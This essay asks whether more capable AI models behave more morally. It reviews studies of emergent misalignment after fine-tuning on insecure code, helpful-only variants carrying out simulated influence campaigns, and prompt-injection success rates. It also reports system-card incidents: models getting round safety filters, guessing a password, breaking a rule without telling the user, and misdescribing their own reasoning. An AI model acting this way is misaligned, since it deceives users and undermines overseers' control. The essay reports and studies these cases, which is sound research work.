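A model can move closer to average human preferences without becoming more moral. The average participant in the Moral Machine preferred to spare people who were physically fit or had high social status. Germany's ethics code for automated driving, which bin Ahmad and Takemoto discuss, calls for equal treatment regardless of such characteristics. A model could follow the code by giving no weight to age, gender, fitness or status, and match the human averages on everything else. By bin Ahmad and Takemoto's rounded figures, its distance from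 the human averages would be about 0.6, no shorter than that of the closest model they tested, even though many people would consider it fairer than the average participant.

The studies also test moral competence much more than moral motivation. The model reads a scenario and picks one of two outcomes, so it can do well by predicting what most people would say, whatever its motives. The studies offer no reward for the wrong answer and don't test whether the model would act on its choice.

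Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu make the same distinction in *Crocodile Tears*, writing that competence does not guarantee character. In April 2025, they gave four widely used models a set of choices designed for human volunteers, running each model 15 times. When the choice was between profit and a moral value such as workers' safety, every model chose the moral value every time. Other choices set two moral values against each other. In one, a chief executive could afford to make a factory safer or to reduce its pollution, but not both. The models rated these choices as difficult, much as people do, yet favoured one side with more certainty than people show. Hubbard and colleagues think this mismatch makes the models less trustworthy, because a model's account of its own deliberation may have little to do with how it decides.

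These results support only part of the public's expectation. Larger models' answers seem to reflect more knowledge of human moral judgement, but participants in the experiments also expected smarter AI to have better motives.

### Training as the explanation

Myers and Everett credit the better alignment of more capable models to developers, who train them on answers people have rated, teach them written principles, and hire testers to provoke bad behaviour before release. Myers and Everett write that an equally capable model without this training would be less well aligned, but they cite no experiment that shows this.

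Takemoto instead thinks the correlation arises because large models absorb human values from the text they learn from. He chose the Moral Machine partly because developers are unlikely to have trained their models on its dilemmas. His data can't settle whether he is right, because he favoured models that had been trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. Models without this training often gave unusable answers.

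The two explanations may apply to different things, since a model can learn from books and websites what most people consider right, while later training can determine what it does with that knowledge. Developers still have to supply the principles, but intelligence may make the later training more effective because a model has to understand a principle before it can follow it in an unfamiliar case.

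A direct test compares two versions of the same model that differ in their training. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety that the AI company Anthropic released with it in July, includes such a comparison. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less training to avoid harm, to find out what the models can do. It asked both versions of Opus 5 to run simulated political influence campaigns, one meant to discourage people from voting and the other to set social groups against each other. The fully trained version refused, while the helpful-only version carried out the tasks, with median scores of 23.5 and 26 out of 32.

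The helpful-only version of the previous model, Opus 4.8, scored 21 and 24 on the same tasks. The more capable model was therefore slightly better at the harmful work when it lacked the training to refuse. This is what one would expect from the orthogonality thesis, although a few simulated tasks can't show how the two versions would differ in their other behavior.

### Making a capable model behave badly

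Researchers can also make a well-behaved model behave badly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models including OpenAI's GPT-4o, training them further on a small set of requests for computer code paired with answers that contained security flaws. None of the examples concerned violence or power. Yet when the researchers asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o about unrelated subjects, some of its answers expressed a wish to take over the world or a willingness to kill people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

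The frequency of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when researchers fine-tuned models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Learning to write flawed code was therefore not enough to change a model's general conduct. It seems to have mattered that the flaws would harm someone who had asked for help.

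This is close to a direct test of the public's belief, because the model's conduct changed far more than its intelligence probably did. The model had the same number of parameters and the same general training as before. If its good conduct had come from its intelligence, a little extra training on code should not have removed that conduct. A full set of ability tests before and after the fine-tuning would strengthen this argument.

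The same finding suggests that a model's good and bad traits come in groups rather than separately, since training on one kind of bad behaviour produced many others. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reviews research suggesting that adopting a whole persona is easier for a model than learning one narrow habit. This could help developers if good examples also improve behaviour broadly. But intelligence seems to be separate from these traits, since a model can take on the bad persona and still give fluent, coherent answers.

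Larger models may even be easier to corrupt. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 openly available models on secure code and on insecure code, and repeated the training with a different random starting point. They asked each model to complete 240 unfinished sentences, including one that began with someone the speaker trusted betraying them. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun and killing them.

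Only two of the 12 models Schreiber and Goldstein tested became clearly worse both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Across all the models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and how much insecure code worsened a model's behavior was 0.67. Models that were better aligned at the start also worsened more. If capability made good behavior more robust, the largest models should have worsened least. However, the study included few very large models, and Schreiber and Goldstein note that the best-aligned models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

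They also found that the damage was usually avoidable. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps, before its answers to other questions got measurably worse. Stopping training at the last safe point preserved an average of 93 per cent of what the models had learned. How developers train a model therefore greatly affects its conduct, which supports Myers and Everett's explanation.

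Harmless training can also produce low rates of emergent misalignment, which is why a comparison with models fine-tuned on secure code matters. *Position* (2026) reports fine-tuning on two data sets with no malicious content, one about aesthetic preferences and one about scatological ones. Of the coherent answers, 5.9 per cent and 4.5 per cent counted as misaligned, about the same as the 6 per cent on Betley's registered questions. Higher rates are harder to explain this way. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow sets of medical, financial and sports examples gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, with 1,344 answers from each.

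### The record of the most advanced systems

Companies don't deliberately fine-tune commercial assistants on sabotaged code, so released models are better evidence of whether more capable AI behaves better in ordinary use. Anthropic's tests mostly suggest that it does. For each model, the company runs about 3,200 sessions in which one AI puts the model into difficult situations, such as a request to help with fraud or a chance to get round a safety measure, and another AI scores the model's behaviour. Opus 5 had better overall alignment scores than Opus 4.8 and the other recent Claude models in the comparison. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, behaves better than its predecessor but not as well as recent models from the company's more capable lines.

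The two rankings don't match exactly, though. Opus 5 also scored better than Claude Mythos 5, which is stronger in areas such as exploiting software vulnerabilities. The mismatches are larger in tests where an attacker hides a malicious command in a web page or document and researchers record how often the model follows it. In a browser test without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7 per cent of attempts on Mythos 5 but only 0.9 per cent on Sonnet 5.

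Another test of this kind included models from several companies. Attackers who had 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded 20 per cent of the time against Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and 30 and 44 per cent of the time against the other two versions. Against Anthropic's Opus 5, they succeeded 2 per cent of the time. A tenfold difference between two leading companies' models probably comes more from training than from intelligence. But Anthropic published these figures about its own product, and a model can fall for a trick without having bad motives.

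Opus 5's remaining failures look more like trying too hard to help than malice. In Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, Opus 5 tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses, about as often as Mythos 5, and did so to finish the user's task. In one case, an early version that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried to guess the password.

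In another case, a nearly finished version opened web pages using a method that its instructions forbade. It considered the rule, came up with a reason not to follow it and didn't tell the user. Anthropic then used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the results suggested that the model was somewhat aware that its action was deceptive. These translations can be wrong, but if this one is right, the model recognised that it was being dishonest and went ahead anyway, combining moral competence with weak moral motivation as in the psychopath example.

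Anthropic's favourable scores also have limits. The company is assessing its own product, and another Claude model scores the sessions. Opus 5 mentioned suspecting a test less often than its predecessors did, but Anthropic found signs that it sometimes took grading into account without saying so. A model that behaves well because it expects to be graded may behave differently when it doesn't expect to be.

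Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8, but it did not behave better in every way. Anthropic found that the two models ignored explicit constraints about equally often. Opus 5 was more accurate overall, but it made up factual claims slightly more often.

Anthropic also used AI to summarise about one and a half million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training. The clearest problem was that the model tended to state answers with more confidence than its reasoning supported. For example, Opus 5 guessed the answer to a puzzle about folding a cube because the puzzle looked familiar, then told the user it had worked out how the lines would meet at the edges.

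Greater ability does not prevent this kind of dishonesty and may make an invented explanation more convincing. But Opus 5's honesty also improved in at least one respect, as Anthropic found that the model disclosed bad or lazy work substantially more readily.

The public may also see better behavior from AI than developers do, because it uses only the models that companies choose to release. If companies hold back capable models that behave badly, the capable ones they release will be disproportionately well behaved. People could then correctly observe that the smarter assistants they use behave better, even if that pattern doesn't hold across all the models companies have built.

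### Fewer failures and higher stakes

A model can behave better on average and still be more dangerous. The expected harm from a system is roughly the number of tasks it performs, multiplied by how often it fails and the average damage per failure. Suppose a new model fails half as often as the old one, but people trust it with ten times as many tasks and each failure does three times as much damage. The expected harm is then 15 times as great.

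Anthropic has judged two of its models to be better behaved than earlier ones but also riskier. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling that model its best aligned "by a significant margin" but also judging that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rates the risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models, even though Sonnet 5 behaved better than its predecessor on most measures.

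When certain filters detect a risky request to Anthropic's Opus 5, they pass it to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 behaves a little worse, so the combined system is slightly less aligned on some measures. Anthropic still believes the combination is safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi concludes that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk keeps rising. He also warns that people may take the absence of a disaster as evidence that the risk is falling. Anthropic agrees that the risk is higher than before Mythos Preview but still calls it very low. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was less certain of its assessment because of recent incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

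The public's expectation that more capable AI will behave better is often right in everyday use. Someone choosing between an old and a new model from the same careful company can reasonably expect the new one to refuse more harmful requests and make fewer moral mistakes. But that expectation is a poor guide to whether a much more capable system can safely work unsupervised, because one failure in ten thousand responses may then matter more than all the others.

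### Could the belief undermine itself?

Myers and Everett conclude that people's judgements may be "approximately correct in the current landscape but for the wrong reasons". They note that more capable systems could stop behaving better if competition pushes companies to spend less on safety, or if developers release open models without safety training. They also worry that the belief itself reduces demand for safety work, which could have the same effect.

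The evidence is strongest for the claim that capable models would behave worse without safety training. The helpful-only version of Opus 5 and the models with emergent misalignment both show that good conduct depends on training.

There is much less evidence that believing smarter AI will be more moral reduces demand for safety work. In Myers and Everett's experiments, people who expected a smarter AI to have better motives often still considered it dangerous, which may be enough to make them want safeguards. An experiment could test this by telling one group that current models behave well largely because of training and testing, and telling a second group nothing about the cause. Both groups would then say how much a company should spend on testing a far more capable successor. If the belief reduces demand for safety work, the first group should ask for more spending than the second, especially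 people who had expected intelligence alone to make an AI behave well.

Companies might keep investing in safety even if public demand for it fell, because customers don't want an assistant that ignores instructions or breaks into other people's computers. But voters influence regulation, and a company under pressure from competitors may do only what the law requires. To find out how much public opinion matters, researchers would need to track companies' safety spending over several years and compare it with changes in public attitudes and laws. Myers and Everett offer no such data.
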